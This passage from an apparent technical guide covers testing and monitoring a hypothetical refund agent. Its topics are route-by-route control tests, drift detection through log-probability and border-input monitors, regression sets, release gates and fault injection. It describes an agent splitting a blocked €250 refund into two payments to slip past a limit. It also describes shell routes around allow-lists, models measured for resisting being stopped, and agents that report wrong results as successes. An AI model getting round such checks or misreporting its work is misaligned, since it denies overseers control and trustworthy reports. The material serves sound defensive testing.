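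Sierra (2026), the company that develops the benchmark, describes further corrections to wrong expected actions and ambiguous tasks in *τ³-Bench*. Many of these corrections came from outside audits, including one by Amazon. A new banking domain requires agents to find the relevant policy among 698 documents and then, for example, freeze a card, open a dispute and issue a temporary credit in the correct order. Success still depends on the changes in the database, so a wrong order counts as a failure only if it results in different data.

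A full comparison catches every unexpected change but needs a single correct answer. Assertions allow several answers but miss any damage their author didn't think of. The refund agent can use both, because the shop doesn't know the right refund for the scratched lamp but does know that nothing else should change:

```python
before = shop.snapshot()
run_agent(model, shop, customer="c81",
          message="The base of the lamp in order 4417 is scratched.")
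after = shop.snapshot()

assert 0 <= after.refunded("4417") <= 120.00
assert after.without("4417") == before.without("4417")
```

The first assertion passes if the agent refunds €45, €50 or €60, or refuses a refund. The second fails if the agent touches any other order or changes the customer's address. The test works with a real model as well as one that returns canned responses, because neither assertion depends on what the agent decides about the scratch.

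### How 157 projects control their agents

Dai and colleagues examined which controls developers of open-source agents use. They collected public GitHub projects that had at least 100 stars in May 2026 and whose models could act through tools, files, commands or a browser. For each of the 157 projects, reviewers read the documentation, code, configuration and tests. They recorded the routes by which the agent could act, the controls on those routes, the tests, and cases where several harmless steps might be dangerous together. Every entry had to cite a specific file. Automated searches and a language model helped find candidates, which people then checked. The researchers didn't measure how often two reviewers would classify the same file the same way.

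In 152 of the projects, the agent had several routes to similar powers. These projects contained the following controls:

| Control | Projects | Share of the 152 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval or authorisation before an action | 142 | 93.4% |
| Sandbox, a closed environment that contains damage | 106 | 69.7% |
| Permission rules for tools, files or modes | 101 | 66.4% |

These figures count any control that exists, whether or not it works, so they include even a sandbox setting with a security flaw. The approval category is also broad, covering both a password on an interface and a prompt that asks the user before each risky command. But reviewers couldn't see controls in hosted services or in a company's own deployment, so some agents may be safer than their code suggests.

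Dai and colleagues also found that developers often apply controls unevenly across equivalent routes, so a control somewhere in a project does not cover them all. Google's Gemini CLI, for example, can act through a command line, a shell, file tools, a browser, web access and extension servers, and a check on one route may not apply to another. In 123 of the 157 projects, reviewers noted that an action checked in interactive use might be reachable in another mode, such as an automatic one. The researchers present these as situations that need review, not as confirmed vulnerabilities.

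The survey also counted how many projects contained each type of test:

| Type of test | Projects | Share of the 157 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional tests | 137 | 87.3% |
| Security or safety tests | 95 | 60.5% |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 | 49.7% |
| Tests with planted instructions or other adversarial input | 8 | 5.1% |

The survey counts a project in a row if it has any tests of that type, so the 60.5% is consistent with the earlier finding that only 7–8% of tests concern security, performance and similar requirements. Some of the security tests are thorough. For example, Browser Use's developers check that an agent can't get around a list of allowed sites by adding login details to a web address, and that the software can block private network addresses. But the survey counts a project with tests like these the same way as a project with a single superficial test.

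### Trying every route

Dai and colleagues recommend that developers define a control by what it protects rather than by the interface. They also recommend writing a test for each powerful route, so that the test fails if somebody removes the control. For the refund agent, the control protects the shop's money. If the shop later added a tool that issues vouchers and an overnight job that settles simple claims in bulk, a €200 check inside the refund tool would cover neither.

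The tester lists everything the agent must never do and every route by which it might happen, then tries all the combinations:

```python
ROUTES = [refund_tool, voucher_tool, overnight_job]
FORBIDDEN = [over_200, strangers_order, more_than_paid]

@pytest.mark.parametrize("route", ROUTES)
@pytest.mark.parametrize("action", FORBIDDEN)
def test_blocked_on_every_route(route, action):
    shop = action.prepare_shop()
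    before = shop.snapshot()
    result = route.attempt(action, shop)
    assert shop.snapshot() == before
    assert result.error == action.expected_error
```

The test runs nine times, once for each pair. It needs no real model because `attempt` sends the forbidden request straight to the harness. Three more tests confirm that a permitted payment succeeds on each route. The developer then switches off one check at a time and reruns the tests. If they all still pass with the €200 voucher check off, the voucher test was passing for some other reason, such as a missing field in its request.

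A developer can find the routes by searching for all code that can write to the ledger, create a voucher or use the payment service's password. If the search finds many places, it is safer to move the check into the payment service, so that every route has to pass through it. The tests remain useful afterwards, since somebody may add a fourth route that bypasses the service.

This method fails when an agent has a general-purpose tool such as a shell, which offers more routes than anyone can list. Wang and colleagues suggest detecting deletions by searching the agent's code for the `rm` command, but a Python program can delete files without it. Even a list of allowed commands can fail. *SABER* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents unrelated to the study of the same name by Cuadron and colleagues, bases some of its tasks on a published vulnerability in which the list checked beforehand didn't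 match what the commands could do when they ran. A shell therefore shouldn't have access to the payment service's password, and the tester can check this by searching the shell's environment and files for it.

The tester should also run the agent with a real model on the case of the cracked €300 table, let the harness block the €250 refund, and see what the agent does next. The agent may correctly hand the case over, or it may issue two refunds of €125, which pass all nine tests unless the shop applies its €200 limit to the whole claim.

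## Detecting changes in behaviour over time

Behaviour drift is a change over time in what an agent does on comparable inputs. For example, an agent that refers the cracked-table claim to a person today may respond to a similar claim next month by splitting the refund into two payments. Live claims often aren't comparable from one month to the next, so the agent's overall figures can change even when the agent has not.

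Suppose the refund agent approved 75% of damage claims in September and 65% in October. In September, customers reported 700 broken items and 300 scratched ones. The agent approved 90% of the claims about broken items and 40% of those about scratches, for a total of 630 + 120 = 750 approvals. In October, it received 500 claims of each kind and approved the same percentages, for a total of 450 + 200 = 650. The overall approval rate fell by ten points even though the agent approved each kind of claim at the same rate as before.

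### Where a change comes from

Four things can change what the agent does in production, and a changed grader can make an unchanged agent look different:

| Source | Example | Evidence that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The provider changes the model | A new version runs under the old name | Saved claims give new results with the same prompt and tools |
| The shop changes prompts or tools | A shorter prompt drops the photograph rule | Restoring the old prompt restores the old results |
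| Customers send different requests | More scratches, fewer broken items | Rates stay the same within each kind of claim |
| Memory or a long session alters the agent | A stored note mixes up two customers | The same claim gives a different result with memory cleared |
| The grader changes | The model that scores politeness gets an update | The grader gives last month's saved runs new scores |

Different causes of drift can look identical from the shop's side. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) groups provider updates, shifts in users' requests and overfull context windows as one class of failure, because in each case the model seems to change although nobody on the deploying team changed it. The shop can narrow down the cause by rerunning saved claims from September with September's prompt, tools and stored notes. If the results still match September's, the model has probably not changed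 in a way that matters for these claims. The tester can then switch to October's prompt, tools and notes one at a time to see which changes the results. If none of them does, the most likely cause is the customers' requests. This only works if the shop has kept dated copies of everything it controls.

The timing of a change is further evidence of its cause. An update usually changes behaviour suddenly, while a gradual change in customers or a growing store of notes tends to change it gradually. *ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT's scores on standard tests over several months and found sudden changes. On a reading-comprehension test, the score fell from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. Scores were stable in April and May and shifted again between June and July, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of new versions. However, an update would also appear gradual if the provider moved its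 customers to the new model gradually.

A long session can change an agent in ways a tester doesn't expect. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, began a model's conversation with 100 exchanges in which the model appeared to have given harmful medical advice. On questions about self-interest, its answers stayed within one percentage point of those it gave after 100 exchanges of correct advice. But it often reasoned until it reached its token limit, and it left 55 of 790 test questions unanswered, compared with none after the correct advice. A tester who scored only the finished answers would have missed this change. The experiment used one small model, so the refund agent needs its own test, in which it receives the same claim once in a fresh conversation and once after sixty messages.

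When the grader is also a language model on someone else's servers, the tester needs to check it for changes too. Suppose the grader passed 90 of 100 September runs for politeness but only 82 of 100 October runs. The tester can give the saved September runs to the October grader. If it passes only 82 of those, the grader has become stricter, and the agent may be as polite as before. Kaplan argues that a biased grader can still detect drift, because its biases largely cancel out when it scores both versions. They don't cancel out if the change is entirely in something the grader can't detect. The shop can keep its grader fixed by running an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own servers.

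### Detecting a changed model from its probabilities

Developers usually reach a model through an API, an interface that accepts requests from other software. An endpoint is an address where a provider serves one model. Developers can't inspect the model behind an endpoint, but they can use statistical tests to check whether its output has changed.

Some APIs return the log probabilities of the most likely next tokens along with the reply. These carry more information than the text, so testers can use them to detect smaller changes. For example, if the probability of the most likely token falls from 61% to 58%, its log probability changes but the reply usually looks the same.

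Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, used this to build a very cheap monitor. It sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the log probabilities. These fluctuate between identical requests, for the same reasons that replies vary at temperature zero, so the monitor compares averages. If aᵢ is the average log probability of token i over N requests in one period, bᵢ is its average over N requests in a later period, and n is the number of different tokens observed, the test statistic is

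S = (|a₁ − b₁| + … + |aₙ − bₙ|) / n.

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.50, −1.20 and −2.90 in one week and −0.48, −1.25 and −2.60 in the next. The differences are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.30, so S is about 0.12. To estimate how often chance would produce a value this large, the software pools the requests from both weeks, splits them at random into two equal groups and computes S again. It repeats this many times. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give an S of at least 0.12, chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.003).

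The researchers tested the method on five small open-weight models and 290 slightly altered versions of them. They had trained some versions a little further, set some of the weights to zero in others, or added random noise. The detection score, known as AUC, is the chance that a comparison with an altered model produces a higher statistic than a comparison of the original with itself, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

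| Method | What it compares | AUC | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Exam questions | Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Comparison of texts | Replies to 25 prompts | 0.670 | $146 |

The costs are for one sample an hour at the price of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Each test compared ten samples with ten others, so at that rate confirming a change would take several hours. The uncertainty ranges of the two best AUCs overlap, so the overall scores don't prove that log-probability tracking detects more than exam questions do. But it did detect smaller changes. It was reliable when the researchers had set about 0.1% of a model's weights to zero, whereas the threshold was about 6% for exam questions and 50% for comparing texts. All three methods were poor at detecting LoRA, a common kind of further training that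 alters a model only slightly.

The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. The combined monitoring time was 42.8 years, or about 375,000 hours, so a false-alarm rate of just 1% per hour would have produced about 3,750 false alarms. To avoid this, the team compared each 24-hour window with the one before it and flagged a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

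The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which many companies host, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. No independent record shows which suspected changes were real. When the researchers asked four companies about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two wouldn't give details, although one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

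### Detecting a changed model from its text alone

Only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs only the text of the replies.

The method relies on border inputs, the few prompts whose first token varies even at temperature zero because two tokens are almost tied. Even a tiny change to the model breaks the tie, and one token then wins every time. The method has three steps:

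1. Send many short random prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep five whose replies differ.
2. Send each of the five 50 times and record how often each first token appears.
3. At regular intervals, send each of the five three more times and compare the replies with the record.

If the model is unchanged and two tokens are equally likely, a prompt gives three identical replies a quarter of the time. The chance that all five prompts do so is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so if all five stop varying, that is strong evidence of a change.

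The method reached an AUC of 0.9, and hourly monitoring cost $2.20 a year. The next-best text-only method reached 0.88 and cost $67 a year. The 0.9 isn't directly comparable with the 0.915 for log-probability tracking, because the 2026 experiments used nine models and a wider range of alterations. In direct comparisons, log-probability tracking was still somewhat better, so a developer whose provider returns log probabilities has little reason to use border inputs.

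The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI, a company that hosts open-weight models, had announced one of these changes in its changelog: requests for a small Mistral model now went to a larger, entirely different model. This is stronger confirmation than the earlier study had for any of its 37 suspected changes.

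### A changed model may behave the same

Both methods are designed to be as sensitive as possible, so they also detect changes that no customer would notice. Neither can distinguish a new model from new chips or software on the provider's servers. In one of the 37 cases, the tokens changed but their probabilities didn't, probably because of a superficial change to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Even a real change to the model may not require the shop to fix anything, for example if the chance that the refund agent pays for the broken lamp falls from 99.2% to 99.1%.

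The monitors can also miss changes that matter. A provider could make its model end replies sooner without changing the first token, although the researchers consider such changes rare. A new safety filter that blocks some finished replies might never react to the letter "x". No test of the model alone can detect that the shop has broken its own prompt.

The researchers recommend using their monitor to trigger more thorough tests. For the refund agent, a monitor that costs a few cents a year can run every hour, and an alarm can trigger a much more expensive rerun of the shop's saved claims. The shop should still rerun the claims at set intervals, in case the monitor misses something.

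### What providers disclose

Developers could rely less on monitors if providers announced their changes. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examines what nine model providers and seven hosting companies publish about changes made after release. It calls a change silent if no disclosure links it to a named version and a date.

A model's name can be an alias, which the provider may point at a newer model, or it can identify a snapshot, a version that should stay fixed. DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. All nine providers offer some dated or numbered names, but other disclosures are much rarer:

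| What the provider publishes | Providers out of 9 |
|---|---|
| A changelog or release notes | 8 |
| Documentation of a name that customers can fix to one snapshot | 5 |
| A list showing which snapshot each alias currently uses | 2 |
| Notes that identify safety-relevant changes | 2 |
| A way to verify that the model served is the one in the safety report | 0 |

Changelogs cover launches and prices more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Only three or four of the nine providers document such changes by version (the paper gives both figures). Together AI is the only host that discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model, which can affect the output. Replicate identifies each version by a hash, a code computed from its contents, so customers can check that a version is identical to the one they tested earlier.

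One author scored the companies, and the other then checked the evidence for each score. The findings concern what companies publish, so they don't show how often models change without notice. A provider with a poor score may rarely change its models.

The refund agent's developers should specify a model snapshot where the provider offers one, and record the model name returned with each reply. A snapshot prevents the provider from quietly substituting a newer model, but it doesn't protect the shop from server faults. In 2025, as Chauvin and colleagues mention, infrastructure bugs degraded replies from Anthropic's Claude models for weeks before anybody detected them, and at worst affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. The host matters too, because Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters by default that OpenAI's own API does not. A shop that moves the same model to another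 host should test the agent as if it had changed the model.

### Comparing two versions on the same claims

To find out whether the agent's behaviour has changed, the shop needs a regression set, a fixed collection of cases that it reruns after each change or at set intervals. Each case for the refund agent contains a customer's message, the order record, any stored notes and a fixed date. The date is easy to forget. If the lamp in a saved case arrived on 1 September and the shop accepts claims for 30 days, an agent that reads the real date will start to refuse the claim in October, and the tester will mistake the refusal for drift.

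Since many of these cases have no single correct answer, the tester can compare the type of outcome instead of marking it right or wrong. For the refund agent, the types might be full refund, partial refund, refusal, question and handover. Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, define drift between two versions as the probability that they produce different types of outcome on the same request:

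D = Pr[ g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x) ],

where x is a request and g is the type of outcome that a version produces. The tester estimates D as the share of cases in the regression set whose outcome type differs.

Counting cases this way catches changes that cancel out in an average, such as eleven new refunds and eleven new refusals. D doesn't detect a change within a type, such as a partial refund that rises from €50 to €110, so the tester also has to compare the amounts.

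An agent can also disagree with itself, so the tester needs a baseline. Suppose the regression set has 200 cases. The tester runs the old version twice, and 10 cases (5%) end differently. Between the old version and the new one, 22 cases (11%) differ. If the two comparisons were independent samples, the pooled rate would be 32/400, or 8%, and the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.08 × 0.92 × (1/200 + 1/200)) = 0.027.

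The six-point difference is then about 2.2 standard errors (z = 2.2), which chance alone would produce roughly one time in 36.

The comparisons are not in fact independent, because they use the same 200 cases. A better test ignores the cases that differ in both comparisons and counts only those that differ in one. If u cases differ only between the two old runs, and v differ only between an old run and the new one, then z = (v − u) / √(u + v). The result depends on how many cases overlap:

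| Differ in both comparisons | Only old against old (u) | Only old against new (v) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 22 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 4 | 16 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 12 | 3.5 |

Whatever the overlap, the new version probably behaves differently. But z doesn't show whether the change is good or bad, or which of the 22 cases it affects. About ten may differ only because of the usual variation between runs. The tester therefore runs each of the 22 cases ten more times on both versions and ignores the original results. Including those results would exaggerate the change, because the tester selected these cases for having differed.

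Suppose the new runs show that nine of the 22 cases vary about as much under either version. In six, the agent now asks for a photograph where it used to refuse, which is an improvement. In four, it hands over claims it used to settle, which takes more staff time. In the last three, it pays for a scratch without a photograph. The shop might accept the extra handovers, but those three cases are a good reason to keep the old version. Abbas and colleagues likewise treat a value of D above zero as a reason to inspect the affected cases, not as a failure. Their paper proposes the measure but doesn't test it on a real system.

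### The ChatGPT comparison of 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023) made comparisons of this kind widely known by testing the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same tasks. GPT-4's accuracy in telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, while GPT-3.5's improved greatly. GPT-4 became less willing to answer sensitive questions but better at answering questions that require several steps of research. Both models made more formatting mistakes when writing code.

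A single average would have hidden most of this, and the formatting mistakes could have broken a harness built to parse only bare code. Kaplan notes that the study also measured how often the same version gave different answers when run again, which was 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. In a regression set of 200 cases, these rates would produce about 6 and 14 differences even if the model had not changed.

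As Chauvin and colleagues point out, the study compared versions that were explicitly different. It shows how much an update can change, not that OpenAI secretly altered a fixed version. Later papers sometimes cite it as evidence of silent updates. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026), for example, states that the share of GPT-4's code that ran directly fell from 52% to 10% without a version change. A test of ChatGPT-5 by Kirgis and colleagues, which Kaplan describes, is closer to the shop's situation. They tested the same model name twice, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. That name was an alias, which the provider could point at a newer version.

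### Measuring drift in tendencies

Some changes are too general to detect with a set of refund claims. After an update, an agent might become more willing to carry out harmful requests or less willing to let a person stop it. Kaplan calls such stable tendencies a model's disposition and designed an instrument to measure small changes in them.

The instrument puts questions to a model and has a second model classify the answers. One set has 30 questions, each in six wordings, about whether the model would take more resources or access than its task needs. Another 30 concern whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 are harmful requests that it should refuse. Drift is the percentage-point change in the share of acceptable answers.

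Kaplan first compared each model with itself, as in the baseline for the refund agent. Across 40 configurations, two samples from the same model typically differed by about three points on the self-interest questions. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. He then calculated the smallest drift that the instrument would detect four times out of five, which is 2.8 standard errors. This was about three points for a model that nearly always gave acceptable answers, and between 6.5 and 11 points for models whose answers varied more. Halving these figures would take four times as many questions. Most of the variation came from the tested models and only 2% to 16% from the classifier, so adding questions would improve precision more than improving the classifier.

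To produce drift of a known strength, Kaplan trained models on 6,000 answers to medical questions and varied the share that contained subtly harmful advice. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, is a reasoning model, and developers can switch its reasoning off. Compared with a version trained only on correct advice, its share of acceptable answers on self-interest changed as follows:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
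|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | −4.7 points |
| 50% | −0.9 points | −15.0 points |
| 75% | −1.2 points | −30.4 points |
| 90% | −8.7 points | −36.1 points |
| 100% | −12.1 points | −42.9 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful advice would have passed as unchanged with reasoning on, but it was 30 points worse with reasoning off. In a separate experiment, about 256 tokens of reasoning, only a few sentences, hid roughly four-fifths of the drift at this level. Developers often shorten or disable reasoning to save time and money. If the shop does so, it has changed its agent even though the model and prompt are the same, and it should run the regression set at the new setting.

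An average over many tendencies can also hide drift in one of them. In a preliminary run with seven kinds of question, the self-interest score of the model trained entirely on harmful advice fell by about 18 points, but its overall score fell by only 2.6, which was within the noise.

Kaplan tested two small open-weight models in plain conversation, without tools, and caused the drift deliberately. The results don't show how much drift an ordinary provider update causes, or whether reasoning hides it as well in larger models. Identical models on different servers also differed by up to about three points, so a tester who finds drift of that size should first check whether both versions ran on the same equipment.

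### Release gates

A release gate is an automatic check that blocks a new version of the agent until it meets set standards. Chishti and colleagues propose that developers write down what the application requires, group the test cases by type of risk and set a threshold for each group. For a code-writing assistant, they suggest that more than 95% of database functions should pass their tests, that all structured output should be correctly formatted, and that no code should fail the security checks. With separate thresholds, an improvement in one group can't compensate for a failure in another.

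The researchers tried the idea by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 prompts and three to five runs of each. Results differed much more between models on tasks with structured output than on tasks involving databases or logins. One database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one of them the next, which the researchers interpret as a possible silent change. With so few runs, ordinary variation explains it just as well. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their thresholds by intuition and that strict thresholds may cause too many false alarms.

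False alarms can make a gate useless, because developers who see it block harmless releases week after week will start to override it. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of cases acceptably, and the gate requires it to handle at least 19 of the 20 cases in a group acceptably. An unchanged agent will fail this gate 26% of the time. If there are five such groups, it has a 78% chance of failing at least one.

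The shop could block a release only if it fails twice in a row, or it could use more cases and set the threshold below the agent's usual rate:

| Gate for one group | Blocks an unchanged agent (95%) | Blocks a worse agent (85%) |
|---|---|---|
| 19 of 20, one attempt | 26% | 82% |
| 19 of 20, must fail twice | 7% | 68% |
| 180 of 200, one attempt | 0.1% | 97% |

Requiring two failures reduces false alarms but also lets more bad versions through. The larger group reduces both errors but needs ten times as many runs. Rules that code enforces don't need this allowance for chance. If a new version of the harness pays out €250 without approval even once, the gate should block that version.

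A gate works only if the shop knows that a new version is coming. The shop can use it to test a new prompt, a new tool or a planned move to another snapshot, but a provider's silent update reaches customers without passing through the gate. For silent updates, the shop depends on scheduled reruns and monitoring.

### Staged rollout

A version that passes the gate may still handle real claims badly, so the shop can introduce it in stages. It can start with a shadow run, in which the new version receives copies of live claims and uses a fake payment tool. This can't harm customers, but if the new version asks a question that the old one didn't, nobody answers it, and the comparison for that claim ends there.

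The shop can then send a small random share of real customers to the new version, and increase the share if all goes well. Each customer should stay with one version, since a claim handled partly by each can't be counted for either. Both versions run during the same weeks, so a wave of broken lamps affects both alike. This removes the problem that made September and October hard to compare.

Sending only a small share of claims to the new version limits the damage but also slows detection. If the shop receives 10,000 claims a month and sends 5% of them to the new version, that version handles 500. Suppose it hands over 13% of its claims and the old version hands over 10%. The difference is about 2.2 standard errors, so after a month the shop has only moderate evidence of a change that would add 300 handovers a month across all customers. A rare but serious error might not appear in those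 500 claims at all.

The shop must also be able to switch back, which requires the old prompt, the old tools and a model snapshot that the provider still serves. Providers retire snapshots. Abraham and Bucknall report that Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until September. The shop should look up the old snapshot's retirement date before it starts a rollout.

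### Live monitoring and its false alarms

After the rollout, the shop can monitor figures that don't require anyone to know the right refund, such as the share of each outcome, the average refund, the number of tool calls per claim and the share of customers who write again within a week. It should calculate these separately for each kind of claim, so that a change in the mix of claims doesn't look like a change in the agent.

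Every additional figure the shop checks increases the number of false alarms. If it checks ten figures a day and investigates any that is more than two standard deviations from its usual value, chance alone will cause about 15 alarms a month. At three standard deviations, it will cause about one. The figures also vary with weekends, sales and holidays, so there will be more false alarms unless the shop allows for these patterns. The higher limit takes longer to reveal a small drift, which is acceptable for the average number of tool calls but not for payments without a photograph. The shop can count those payments and investigate each one.

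A figure can also remain steady while the system's behaviour changes. Bajaj cites a case where a system's accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five periods while the diversity of its output fell to less than a sixth of its former level. The refund agent could fail in a similar way if it started paying €50 for every scratch, however deep. The average refund and the approval rate might hardly change, so the shop should also monitor how widely the amounts vary.

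### Keeping the regression set useful

A regression set becomes less representative as the shop changes. It may contain forty claims about lamps and none about the garden furniture the shop began selling in spring. When the shop extends its deadline from 30 days to 60, some saved outcomes become wrong. Developers also gradually tune the prompt to fit the saved cases.

Replacing the whole set would solve these problems but prevent testers from comparing results over time. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. The refund agent's testers could keep 200 cases unchanged and draw another 100 every month from recent claims, after removing customers' personal details. They can't compare results on October's fresh cases with September's, because the claims differ, but they can compare the old and new versions of the agent by running both on the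 same 100 cases.

When testers have to replace cases in the persistent set, they should record the date and compare new results with earlier ones only on the remaining cases, so replacing 40 of the 200 leaves 160 to compare. They should also run every case several times while a version is still available, and save the trajectories. Once the provider retires that version, nobody can measure how often its results differed between runs, and without that baseline the shop can't tell whether changed results on 22 cases are unusual.

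## Injecting faults to see how an agent fails

The refund agent depends on an order database, a courier's tracking service, a payment service and a model on another company's servers, and each of them sometimes fails. A tester who waits for real failures will see only a few, and customers will see them too. Fault injection means deliberately making a tool, message or service fail to see how the agent responds. Tests of the harness do this with mocked errors, but a full experiment also runs the real model, because after many kinds of fault the model's output determines what the agent does next.

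The shop can't prevent every failure, so it wants its agent to fail gracefully. In a graceful failure, somebody notices and reports the problem, the damage stays limited, and staff reverse it where possible. The opposite is a silent failure, in which the agent reports a wrong result as a success.

### Choosing the fault

The tester first chooses a boundary, a point where information passes from one part of the system to another. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that injects faults at three boundaries. In a tool call, it can add a delay, raise a timeout, report that the tool doesn't exist or return a malformed result. In a call to the model, it can also imitate a network error or a rate limit, which is a provider's temporary refusal to accept more requests. It can delay,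 drop or shorten a message between agents.

For the refund agent, a tester might begin with seven faults in the order look-up for the €120 lamp:

| Fault | What the look-up returns | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Nothing within 30 seconds | Try again a few times, then report the problem |
| Missing tool | An error because the tool doesn't exist | Hand the case over |
| Malformed reply | Half a record, which won't parse | Request it again |
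| Partial reply | A valid record without the earlier refunds | Notice the gap and request them |
| Changed schema | A price of 12000, now in cents | Hand over instead of reading it as €12,000 |
| Stale data | Yesterday's record, without this morning's €50 refund | Check the ledger |
| Plausible wrong value | A price of €180 | Compare it with the invoice |

The timeout, the missing tool and the malformed reply produce errors that the harness can detect. The other four faults produce a record that parses, so a developer has to write a check for them or rely on the model to detect them.

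The tester also decides when the fault occurs and how long it lasts. A transient fault affects one call and then clears, an intermittent fault comes and goes, and a permanent fault remains until somebody repairs it. Timing matters most around a payment, because a timeout can leave it unclear whether the money has moved.

### Running matched cases

A fault-injection experiment then has five steps:

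1. Choose a case with a known answer, such as the lamp that arrived in pieces, for which the agent should refund €120.
2. Run the case several times with the injector in place but switched off.
3. Run it equally often with the fault switched on and everything else unchanged.
4. Record every call in which the fault occurred.
5. Classify each run by the ledger, the trajectory and the message to the customer.

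The injector can be a small wrapper around a tool:

```python
class FaultyTool:
    def __init__(self, tool, fault, first, last):
        self.tool, self.fault = tool, fault
        self.first, self.last = first, last
        self.calls, self.fired = 0, []

    def __call__(self, **args):
        self.calls += 1
        if self.first <= self.calls <= self.last:
            self.fired.append(self.calls)
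            return self.fault(self.tool, args)
        return self.tool(**args)

def wrong_price(tool, args):
    record = tool(**args)
    return {**record, "paid": 180.00}

look_up = FaultyTool(look_up_order, wrong_price, first=1, last=1)
```

With `first` and `last` both set to 1, only the first look-up returns the wrong price. Setting `last` to infinity makes the fault permanent.

The injector could itself disturb the agent, for example by slowing it down. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) checked for this by running each task without an injector, with an injector that passed everything through unchanged, and with an injector that introduced faults. Scores in the two fault-free conditions did not differ significantly.

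Recording which faults fired matters because a scheduled fault may never occur. Iannillo and colleagues assigned 450 runs to the fault condition, but no fault fired in 55 of them, in 29 cases because the agent never called a tool. The average score fell by 60% across all 450 runs and by 67% when those 55 were excluded. A tester should report both figures, since the runs in which an agent calls no tools are not a random sample.

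Matching each faulty run with a clean one separates the damage done by the fault from failures that would have happened anyway. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, count only pairs whose clean run succeeded:

loss = pairs in which the faulty run fails / all pairs in which the clean run succeeds.

If the refund agent succeeds in 90 clean runs and fails in 27 of the matching runs with injected faults, the loss is 30%. Some of that loss is ordinary variation between runs. An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs would show a loss of about 10% even if the injector did nothing, so the tester needs a second set of clean runs for comparison.

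The same caution applies to speed. Seyedghorban and colleagues delayed a single model call by one second and divided the extra running time by the delay. The ratio averaged 1.05 in a small workflow with two agents. In ChatDev, where several agents develop software by talking to each other, it averaged 48, but the median was 14. A few very long runs evidently raised the average, and some may have been long for reasons unrelated to the delay.

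### How many runs a fault reaches

If each tool step has a probability q of meeting a fault, the share of runs with at least one fault in n steps is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With a fault rate of 20% per step, 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, of runs with five tool steps have at least one fault. At a rate of 5%, 23% do. An agent that takes ten steps for the same work has a fault in 89% of runs at the 20% rate, so part of its worse result would come from the number of steps rather than how it handles faults.

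The number of these runs that get stuck depends on how long the faults last. Suppose the agent tries each call up to three times. If every attempt has an independent 20% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is 0.2³, or 0.8%, and only about 4% of five-step runs get stuck. If the faults are permanent, retries don't help, and all 67% of runs that hit a fault get stuck. A benchmark's fault rate therefore means little unless we also know how long its faults last.

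### Five outcomes instead of one success rate

A single success rate treats an agent that admits it can't reach the order database the same as one that invents a price. The tester can instead sort runs into five classes, shown here for the lamp that arrived in pieces:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Completed | The agent repeats the look-up and refunds €120 |
| Stopped and reported | It tells the customer that it can't see the order and has paid nothing |
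| Handed over | It passes the case to staff with a note about what failed |
| Silently wrong | It refunds €60 and calls this the full price |
| Harmful | It refunds €120 twice, or refunds a stranger's order |

When a run fits two classes, for example because the agent pays twice and reports one successful refund, the tester should assign the more serious class.

Suppose two refund agents each complete 70 of 100 faulty runs:

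| Outcome | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | 70 | 70 |
| Stopped and reported | 15 | 3 |
| Handed over | 12 | 2 |
| Silently wrong | 2 | 18 |
| Harmful | 1 | 7 |

If faults like these affect 3% of the shop's 10,000 monthly claims, or 300 runs, agent A would produce about 9 silently wrong or harmful results a month and agent B about 75. Agent A would also leave 66 more claims than agent B for staff to finish, which would take 11 hours at ten minutes each. Most shops would accept this extra work. But one harmful run in 100 is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%, so the shop needs more test runs before it can call agent A safe.

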